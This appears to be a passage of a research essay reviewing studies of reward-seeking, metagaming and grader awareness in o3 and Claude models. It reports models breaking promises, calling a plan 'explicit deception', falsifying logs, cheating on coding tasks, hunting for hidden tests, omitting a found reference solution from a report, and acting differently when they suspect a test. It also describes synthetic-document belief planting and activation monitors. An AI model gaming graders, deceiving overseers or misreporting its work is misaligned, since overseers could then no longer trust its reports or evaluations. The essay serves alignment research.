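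A reader suggested in the comments that capabilities training creates a drive towards reward, scores or looking good, that safety training removes or at least masks this drive, and that more reinforcement learning would probably bring it back. One of the researchers had the same impression, but thought the behaviour also depended heavily on what kind of task the model assumes it is facing. For this researcher, the biggest open question was how much of the drive safety training removes and how much it hides.

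Another commenter thought only a model close to what Redwood Research calls a classic reward-seeker would take such obvious bait, since a model with a hidden long-term aim would avoid giving itself away. The researcher had several answers:

- The model often didn't seem to think it was revealing anything. Its reasoning concluded that nobody would catch it, or that the developers intended it to follow the hint, or reached no clear conclusion.
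- Training had not yet put much pressure on the model to look aligned, so it had little reason to treat looking misaligned as costly.
- It could correctly expect that misbehaviour this minor would neither delay its release nor lead to training that changed its aims.
- A model that first sought reward for the sake of a long-term aim might later do so out of habit, without thinking of the aim each time.

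These answers show that a model that goes for the stated reward could still have a hidden aim. They are not evidence that this model had one, and the researcher doubted that it was capable enough to pursue one coherently. The researcher worried that people would take loose signs of reward-seeking in a toy task as proof that a model has no further aim in more serious situations. The researcher's conclusion about this checkpoint's motive was "we can't tell what it is".

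They also disagreed about why the released o3 follows the hint less often. The commenter assumed that OpenAI had not trained the model on prompts like this one, and inferred that the improvement had carried over from other training, mostly for the right reasons. The researcher replied that o3 had partly learned to recognise traps. When it gives the even number, its reasoning contains long passages about whether it is being evaluated. But the researchers had not tested whether these passages cause the better behaviour, for instance by rerunning the model from different points in its reasoning.

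### The trouble with putting the belief in the prompt

Højmark and colleagues included the number task in a set of five prompt-based tests of the early and late checkpoints. Each checkpoint scored higher on two of the tests, and they tied on the fifth. The clear ordering in the toy environment therefore doesn't extend to prompt-based tests in general.

The researchers also designed a more systematic test. The model had to write a short Python function, and the prompt stated that a grader rewards one coding style while the user or OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. A second version of the prompt swapped the two preferences. The difference between the model's responses to the two versions shows whose preference it follows. When they instructed a model to please one party above all others, the test correctly identified that party.

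Both o3 checkpoints sided with the grader, but how strongly depended on where the statement appeared. With the statement in the user's message, the gap between grader and users grew from 56 percentage points at the early checkpoint to 69 at the late one, while the gap between grader and leadership fell from 50 to 48. With the statement in the system or developer message, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps. GPT-5.5 was even more erratic. Adding one line that labelled the task a "subtle bug" moved its gap between grader and users from about +40 to about −5.

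Højmark and colleagues write that such tests can sometimes detect reward-seeking but are "bound to fail" as a reliable measure of it. A model may not believe a false claim in its prompt, especially an implausible one. It may also recognise the conflict as a test and do what it thinks the tester wants. In one transcript, the late checkpoint noted that following the grader's taste would score better, but it wondered whether the dataset was testing loyalty to OpenAI's leadership and chose the leadership's style.

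Clear cases like that were rare. More often the reasoning was long and went back and forth, so nobody could tell which thought had produced the answer. OpenAI's excerpts of unprompted reasoning about graders are no easier to interpret, because the model refers to both "the evaluation" and "the training environment".

The erratic effect of placement is a better objection to prompt-based tests because it doesn't depend on what anyone expected to find. Højmark and colleagues' complaint that the tests didn't show the increase in reward-seeking they expected during training is weaker. Perhaps there was no increase, and they accept that these signals would look much the same either way.

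### Moving the belief into the weights

Their alternative is to train the belief into the model. In synthetic document finetuning, a language model writes thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides, that treat an invented fact as true. The model under study then trains on these documents as it once trained on ordinary text. The later test prompt doesn't mention the fact, so it has no obvious clue to what is being tested.

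The invented facts concern three Python style choices that don't affect whether a program is correct: two ways of building a list, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. The documents describe which option a party prefers but never show an AI acting on that preference, because the model might then just imitate this.

Højmark and colleagues first tried teaching a model one party's preference at a time, but this didn't work. A model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required one way of building lists. It concluded that the leadership must support European law, and adopted that style. Similarly, a model that learns what the grader likes might infer that users like it too, and write that way to please them.

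So they set two parties against each other. One copy of the model trains on documents in which the grader G prefers a feature f and another party D prefers the opposite, ¬f. A second copy trains on documents that make the reverse claims. With R for the share of a copy's programs that show f, the grader gap is

$$R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

If the first copy uses double quotes in 90% of its programs and the second in 15%, the gap is 75 percentage points in the grader's favour. A gap of zero means the two parties have equal influence or neither has any.

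Percentage points understate changes near 0% and 100%, so the main results use log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), instead of the rate p. A rise from 2% to 10% and a rise from 46% to 54% are both 8 points, but in log-odds the first is 1.69 and the second is 0.32.

Log-odds also make it easier to see what the gap measures. Suppose the grader's preference shifts the log-odds by g towards the style it favours, and the other party's preference shifts them by d towards the style that party favours. Starting from a baseline b, the first copy ends at b + g − d and the second at b − g + d, so the gap is 2(g − d). The gap can therefore grow because the grader has gained influence or because the other party has lost it.

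### The trend over o3's training

Højmark and colleagues used four checkpoints of o3 from before its safety training. They included four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. They expected European law to matter least. They finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three features and two directions, and tested the copies on 14 coding tasks.

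The average gap on these tasks grew from the early to the late checkpoints for every pair that included the grader, with a probability above 99.9%. The gap changed comparatively little for pairs without the grader. The probability that it increased was 62% for users against leadership, 84% for leadership against European law and 98% for users against European law.

The grader's influence most likely increased. The pairs without the grader don't by themselves rule out that the other three parties all lost the same amount of influence instead. But European law probably had little influence to lose, and the gap between it and the grader grew too.

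The trend was clear on short Python problems, but the evidence for growth was weak on longer exercises, and the gap between grader and users probably shrank on programming tasks that also posed an ethical dilemma. The probabilities account for the limited number of programs but not for differences between finetuning runs, because each setting had only one run. When the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates ranged only from 82% to 86%, though the five sets of documents overlapped heavily.

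All four checkpoints come from one training run. Højmark and colleagues had no matching run in which o3 saw fewer scores or test results, so the trend can't show whether visible rewards contributed to it.

Better memory of the invented facts could also explain the growing gap. The late checkpoint mentioned these facts in its reasoning more often than the early one, even in responses of similar length. Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only responses that recalled a preference correctly. The gap still grew for every pair with the grader, with a probability of at least 99.7%. However, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses on each of ten tasks, and none on several.

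A deeper problem is that the filter also doesn't ensure the models were choosing between two preferences. On the four tasks where the researchers counted mentions of preferences, the models wrote almost only about the grader's. A model that considers only the grader's preference might treat it as a guide to good code, which is the inference the second party was supposed to block.

Forgetting what the other party prefers may itself be a sign of reward-seeking, though. After training on documents about both OpenAI's leadership and European law, the model trained to please the leadership could say what European law preferred only 27% of the time. After training on the documents about European law alone, it answered correctly every time. So it could learn the fact, but what it recalled depended partly on whom it was trying to please.

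Graders may also come to mind because they are more closely related to code than users or laws are. Højmark and colleagues suggest comparing the grader with Python's official style guide, but have not yet done so.

### Promises and false reports

The honesty experiment used the same method but gave the model a more serious choice. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set reverses these roles. In the test, the model can finish a programming task only with a restricted tool. To get the access it needs, it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool.

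The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when they said that it rewards honesty. The early checkpoint's rates were 40% and 24%. The gap between the two conditions therefore grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, or from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds.

The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before reading any of the documents, so the 87% doesn't mean that they taught it to lie. Learning that the grader wanted honesty changed its behaviour, but learning that the leadership wanted it made almost no difference.

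The early checkpoint broke its promise much less often after either set of documents, probably because both sets discuss honesty at length. It seems to have responded more to their subject than to who was asking. The comparison between checkpoints is therefore better evidence than any of the four rates alone.

In a transcript that the researchers selected, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasoned that keeping its word would make the grader's unit tests fail. It called its plan "explicit deception" and went ahead. The model considered both preferences here, unlike in most of the coding-style responses.

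In a second test, the model had to either report regulatory data honestly and accept the consequences, or falsify the report. The documents again made a small difference to the early checkpoint and a large one to the late checkpoint.

### Checking the method on known cases

Nobody knows from other evidence how strongly o3 seeks reward, so Højmark and colleagues tried the method on models whose tendencies they knew. They trained three copies of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified whom each copy was trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned that way, and the training to please users was the least successful of the three.

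Redwood Research's two test-editing models were a more independent check. The table shows the gap in percentage points for one feature, how the code builds lists, on short Python problems.

| Model | Grader against users | Average over all three opponents |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, original | 29 | 33 |
| gpt-oss-120b, trained to hack | 83 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5, original | 0 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5, trained to hack | 7 | 15 |

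A narrow habit of editing tests would not by itself explain why gpt-oss-120b changed how it builds lists, because the documents never mentioned editing tests. Its training seems to have produced a broader tendency to satisfy graders. Redwood had also reported that this model learned to seek reward faster than the Kimi model and reasoned about reward more openly, which matches the sizes of the gaps. But the documents were about OpenAI's graders and leadership, and the Kimi model, which comes from a Chinese company, may not regard either as relevant to itself.

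### What the grader gap leaves open

A model can learn an invented fact without acting on it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find flaws. The documents did not prevent the broader misalignment that may follow when a model learns to hack, although inoculation prompting with a similar message can partly prevent it.

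To make their invented facts more prominent, Højmark and colleagues didn't mix in ordinary text and dropped a marker that the usual recipe puts before each document. The honesty results show that the facts could then change behaviour, at least in situations like those in the documents. But a model that shows no gap may have no tendency to cater to graders, or it may not have recalled the facts.

Finetuning can also weaken the tendency that a researcher wants to measure. *Propensities Please* (2026) reports that further training tended to erode reward-seeking in a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood had trained to seek reward. Unlike the other models in the study, this one barely mentioned the facts from the documents in its reasoning. Højmark and colleagues did check that their two hacking models still hacked after reading the documents. But if finetuning weakened the tendency more in o3's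 early checkpoint than in its late one, part of the trend would come from the method.

A model might also recognise the documents as fake. The researchers scanned about 80,000 responses for signs of this and found one, from a hacking model that wondered whether the information about graders was a red herring. The scan could catch only doubts that a model wrote down. The researchers are unsure whether the method will work on more capable models, which may notice that someone has altered their beliefs.

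Even a perfect measurement of the grader gap would not show whether a model values approval for its own sake or wants it in order to avoid retraining. Another pair of documents could help distinguish these motives. Both would state that the grader prefers double quotes, but one would add that developers discard the grader's scores. A model that seeks approval to get real reward or avoid retraining should then stop favoring double quotes. A model that values approval itself should keep using them, but so should one that merely has a habit of writing what graders like.

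## Graders the model infers without seeing them

Højmark and colleagues told models what a grader wanted, in a prompt or in invented documents. Models also reason about graders that nobody has mentioned. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe how this reasoning increased during o3's training. They call it metagaming, a term from tabletop games for using knowledge from outside the game to decide what to do in it. For a model, it means reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task's scenario.

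The definition of metagaming excludes tasks that already explain how feedback works, so a metagaming model is always inferring or assuming something about the feedback. The model doesn't have to know whether it is in training, and it can be wrong about the grader. For example, it might correctly suspect that it is in a safety test but wrongly conclude that the tester rewards following every instruction, including dangerous ones.

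In one transcript, o3 was working on an impossible software task. It considered whether "hidden tests" would run after it submitted its answer, and whether they would catch its workaround for a requirement. In another, it guessed that a language model would score how believable its answer was, or that a program would look for certain keywords.

### Metagaming during o3's training

Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied part of o3's capabilities-focused training, before any safety training. A monitor that read the model's reasoning flagged more metagaming as training went on, in alignment tests, in games and in the hard engineering tasks that OpenAI uses to measure capabilities.

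They also measured how often the model said it might be in an alignment test. On alignment tests, this rose from 2% to 20.6% of responses, although o3 had not trained on any alignment tasks. It stayed at zero on capabilities tests, so the increase did not extend to every kind of test. The increase in metagaming on engineering tasks is more relevant to visible rewards, because those tasks look most like the ones o3 was rewarded for in training.

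A model that writes more will mention graders more often. Schoen and Nitishinskaya checked for this effect with a task in which the agent records measurements above a permitted limit and can falsify the log. The share of responses with metagaming rose steadily over training, while the amount of reasoning per response stayed roughly constant.

The model also did not get significantly better at telling real transcripts from tests when asked directly. Training therefore seems to have changed how often o3 thought about its situation more than how well it could recognise it. This is consistent with o3 already having a concept of grading from its training text.

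One comparison suggests when a model reasons about an unseen grader. Before answering a set of questions, the model was told that a score above some threshold would block its deployment. Over training, it reasoned more and more about being evaluated. There was no such increase when the experimenters reversed the rule, so that a score below the threshold would block deployment. The earlier formula for a display's value gives a possible reason. The best choice depends on what the real grader rewards under the original rule, but under the reversed rule good answers are best regardless, so more information about the grader has no value. However, a rule that punishes good answers is also stranger, and that alone could have prompted the reasoning.

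Later in training, the model more often searched its environment for a grader that it assumed was there. This isn't necessarily pursuit of reward, since a programmer with no test report would also look for the tests. Terms such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" also increasingly referred to some outside judge. Noticing this took extensive manual reading, and a simple search for the word "reward" would have missed these terms.

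Successful reward hacking stayed very rare across all the training environments in this period, so it probably wasn't the reason metagaming spread. Metagaming could have helped without cheating, since a model that wonders which cases the hidden tests cover may handle more of those cases correctly. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think metagaming is broadly useful for getting high reward, but they did not measure whether it raised o3's reward. It could also be a by-product of something else that training strengthened. In a task where the model could lie to a safety board about its survey answers, it came to reason much more about oversight and reward but misbehaved about as often as before.

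These results concern what the model can see in the current episode. o3 may well have seen test results in some of its training tasks, and it may have learned to think about graders there and then carried the habit over to tasks without visible results. The results don't show whether the habit would have formed in a run with no visible signals at all, and no one has published such a run.

Later safety training reduced metagaming much more on the log task than on the impossible software task. On the software task, it fell from 62.1% of responses at the late checkpoint to 58.3% in the released o3. On the log task, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The released model may have stopped thinking about graders on the log task, or it may have stopped writing those thoughts down. Metagaming is rare in ordinary use. It appeared in about 0.01% of sampled conversations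 with OpenAI's coding agent Codex inside the company, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

### Grader awareness in a model's activations

To find thoughts that a model doesn't write down, researchers have to look at its activations, the numbers its network computes as it reads and writes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes such a study on coding tasks from reinforcement learning. The two are configurations of one model, released in June, but Anthropic ran the study on another version, whose differences from the final one could change the results considerably.

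The main tool was a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into short English descriptions. The researchers picked 50 random tokens that the model had written in each episode, generated a description for each token, and had a judge look for signs that the model was thinking about a grader. A Claude model then read the flagged descriptions in context and made the final decision. It also sorted the cases into "nominal" awareness, where the model being studied only registers that a grader exists, and "exploitative" awareness, where it considers how the grader will interpret what it does.

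Descriptions of a model's activations can add to what a transcript shows. In one case from the wider monitoring of training, a coding agent found the reference solution in its project's version history, which the task did not forbid it to read. It matched the solution and justified a choice of name as reasonably concise. The description of its activations at that point referred to reasoning that had to look like "good engineering practice", not just "matching the grader". The agent's final report did not mention the reference solution.

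Anthropic warns that these descriptions can be hallucinations, and the sampling makes the rates harder to interpret. If the model is thinking about its grader at 1% of its tokens, a sample of 50 has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of containing at least one such token, so the method would miss most of these episodes. But if one description in 200 mentioned a grader by mistake, about 22% of episodes would contain at least one false alarm. The second reading should remove many of these, but the model that did it also had a summary of the training environment, which may have made it more likely to report grader awareness where a judge was scoring the work.

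The researchers therefore checked the results with probes, which don't rely on a judge. They took the activations at the end of a short prompt that describes the assistant writing code in training, to be graded for correctness, and subtracted those for a prompt that mentions only writing code. The difference is a direction v in the space of activations. For each sampled token t with activations h_t, and with h̄ as the average over all the activations they had collected, the score is

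$$s_t=\cos\big(h_t-\bar h,\;v\big)$$

The score is 1 when the two directions are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. Episodes the first method had flagged scored higher on the probes than similar episodes it had not flagged. A third tool, the sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many separate features, did not detect grader awareness.

### Where the awareness appears and what it changes

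Anthropic had classified its coding environments by how easily a model could exploit the grader. In the high-risk environments, where another AI model judges aspects of the agent's behaviour, both kinds of awareness were more common, and exploitative awareness occurred almost nowhere else. Anthropic gives the rates only in charts. In its commentary *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), the consultancy Digital Applied reads the charts as showing some grader awareness in roughly 24% of episodes in high-risk environments, including 6% with exploitative awareness, compared with about 3% and 0.5% in low-risk ones.

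This pattern makes sense if the model thinks about graders when doing so could raise its reward. How the agent describes its work doesn't change the result of a unit test, but it may change the score from a judge that reads the description.

Awareness in the high-risk environments also rose over training, with nominal awareness rising more than exploitative awareness. A monitor that looked for references to non-existent guidelines in the model's written reasoning also found an increase, but it flagged far fewer episodes, so most of this model's awareness did not appear in its written reasoning.

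In the most informative experiment, the researchers weakened the activation directions associated with grader awareness while the model worked on high-risk tasks. The change was small enough to leave the quality of its text almost unaffected. The model less often flagged minor decisions as judgement calls, advertised its own good conduct, or announced that it had followed the user's instructions. The part of the reward that depends on behaviour also fell, and it fell most when the researchers weakened the direction that corresponded most specifically to exploiting a judge. The content and approach of the solutions changed little, although Anthropic did not measure this.

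This result shows that something in those directions causally contributes to behaviour that earns reward, but it is less clear that this is a belief about a grader. Two of the three directions came from prompts about exploiting a language model judge, and one of these prompts mentioned using "a style" to do it. Such a direction may partly represent an ingratiating way of writing, in which case weakening it would remove the habits directly, whatever the model believed about its grader.

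Transcripts of real coding work inside Anthropic showed little grader awareness, about 3% by Digital Applied's reading. To find out why, the researchers made training prompts look more like real use by making the requests more natural and adding parts of the software that surrounds the model in deployment. The three habits became rarer and the reward fell, but grader awareness decreased only modestly. So the habits must also depend on other features of the prompts. A model could learn to hedge whenever a request looks like a training task, without considering who will score the answer.

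### Figures from later Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reported how often the model wrote about a grader during reinforcement learning. A rater based on Claude Opus 4.8 counted the episodes in which the model did this when the prompt had not mentioned a grader. At the start of reinforcement learning, these were already a majority of the longer agentic coding episodes, and the rate stayed fairly constant afterwards. In environments that train alignment, the rate was around 5% at the end of reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 5 wrote about graders at a similar rate on matched coding tasks.

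The June monitor looked for references to guidelines that don't exist, while the September rater counted any reasoning about a grader, so these figures do not show that silent awareness turned into written awareness. In a mathematics episode that Anthropic published as an example, the model referred to a grader only twice. In most of the flagged cases, the model did not try to game anything.

The high starting rate suggests that the tendency existed before this round of reinforcement learning. It may have come from pretraining or from imitation of earlier models' reasoning. But each point on Anthropic's chart pools a sixth of the run, so the chart would not show a rapid increase near the beginning, like the one in the experiment by Wong and colleagues, where a small model went from almost no cheating to regular cheating within about 100 updates.

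Mythos 5.1 also reasoned about graders often but rarely cheated successfully. On a large set of agentic coding environments, it earned reward by cheating in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. Attempts were much more common. On the environments it shared with recent models, the classifier flagged 20% to 28% of each model's episodes for trying to get answers, reference solutions or hidden tests from outside the task's own materials. A low success rate can therefore reflect well-guarded environments as much as a model's restraint. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report only successful cheating for o3, so o3 may also have tried to cheat more often than its very low rate suggests.

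*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2's activations linked a suspicion of being tested to a concrete choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. This is the closest figure for the newest model, but it concerns tests rather than training graders.

### Whether the signal has to be visible

A language model can think about its grader without seeing a reward signal, and it can probably act on those thoughts without seeing one either. The steering experiment supports the second claim, as does the growing grader gap in o3, which appeared in tests that showed no score. Neither result establishes that a model pursues reward for its own sake, but both support the earlier argument that hiding the reward signal is not enough to keep a pretrained model from aiming at reward.

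The appearance of a task can give a model some of the information that a display would, as the lamp that usually marked the good arm did in the two-armed bandit. For example, a request may have the typical wording of a judged coding task. If that wording reliably predicts the grader, a model can learn to write for that grader without receiving any score during the episode.

A model that has to guess about its grader will sometimes be wrong, which weakens the training signal for acting on its guesses. Suppose acting on a correct guess gains as much as acting on a wrong one loses. A model that guesses correctly 60% of the time then keeps 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 of the advantage it would have with perfect information. The policy gradient towards acting on its guesses is only a fifth as strong, so the same change takes about five times as many updates.

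Being more certain about the grader doesn't always make a model cheat more. Suppose a model only maximizes reward, and earns 1 for a pass and −1 for a failure. Honest work passes 60% of the time, for an average reward of 0.2. The model can also use a trick that always passes with some graders and always fails with the others.

| Share of graders that the trick fools | How often the model cheats if it knows only this share | How often it cheats if it knows which grader it has | Reward gained by knowing |
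|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Never | 30% | 0.24 |
| 50% | Never | 50% | 0.40 |
| 70% | Always | 70% | 0.36 |
| 90% | Always | 90% | 0.12 |

When the trick usually fails, uncertainty keeps the model from cheating, so showing it the grader leads it to cheat more. Showing it the grader when the trick usually works makes it honest in the cases where it would be caught. In every row, the model earns more reward when it knows its grader, so training would favour using that information.

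A small experiment on Claude models shows that explicit information can still change the behaviour of a model that infers a great deal. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with or without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Adding the line reduced cheating from 34% of runs to 7% for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. So Fable 5.2 either had not inferred this without being told or had not been sure enough to act on it. It may also have read the line as a hint that cheating was unwelcome. peralice calls the results very tentative.

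Visible signals are also more specific than inferred ones. A model may be certain that hidden tests exist and still not know which of them its program fails. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating in *ImpossibleBench* because models lacked this detail. Lacking it also makes honest work harder, as it did for the model that Gehring and colleagues trained without test reports.

A model's belief about its grader, inferred from the prompt, can shape its first action, whereas a score comes only after an attempt. But the score can correct a mistaken belief while the model still has time to try again. For example, GPT-4o mini sometimes cheated on the harder checklist task after its honest report earned a low reward.

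This complicates the two-copy experiment proposed earlier, in which one copy of a model sees its score during training and the other does not. The copy without scores could still learn to predict its grader from the wording of the tasks. If both copies ended up pursuing reward equally, the experimenter might wrongly conclude that information about reward makes no difference. A better design would also vary how well the wording predicts the grader. In half the training runs, each type of task would always have the same grader. In the other half, the experimenter would assign graders at random, so that only the copy that sees its score could find out what its current grader rewards.
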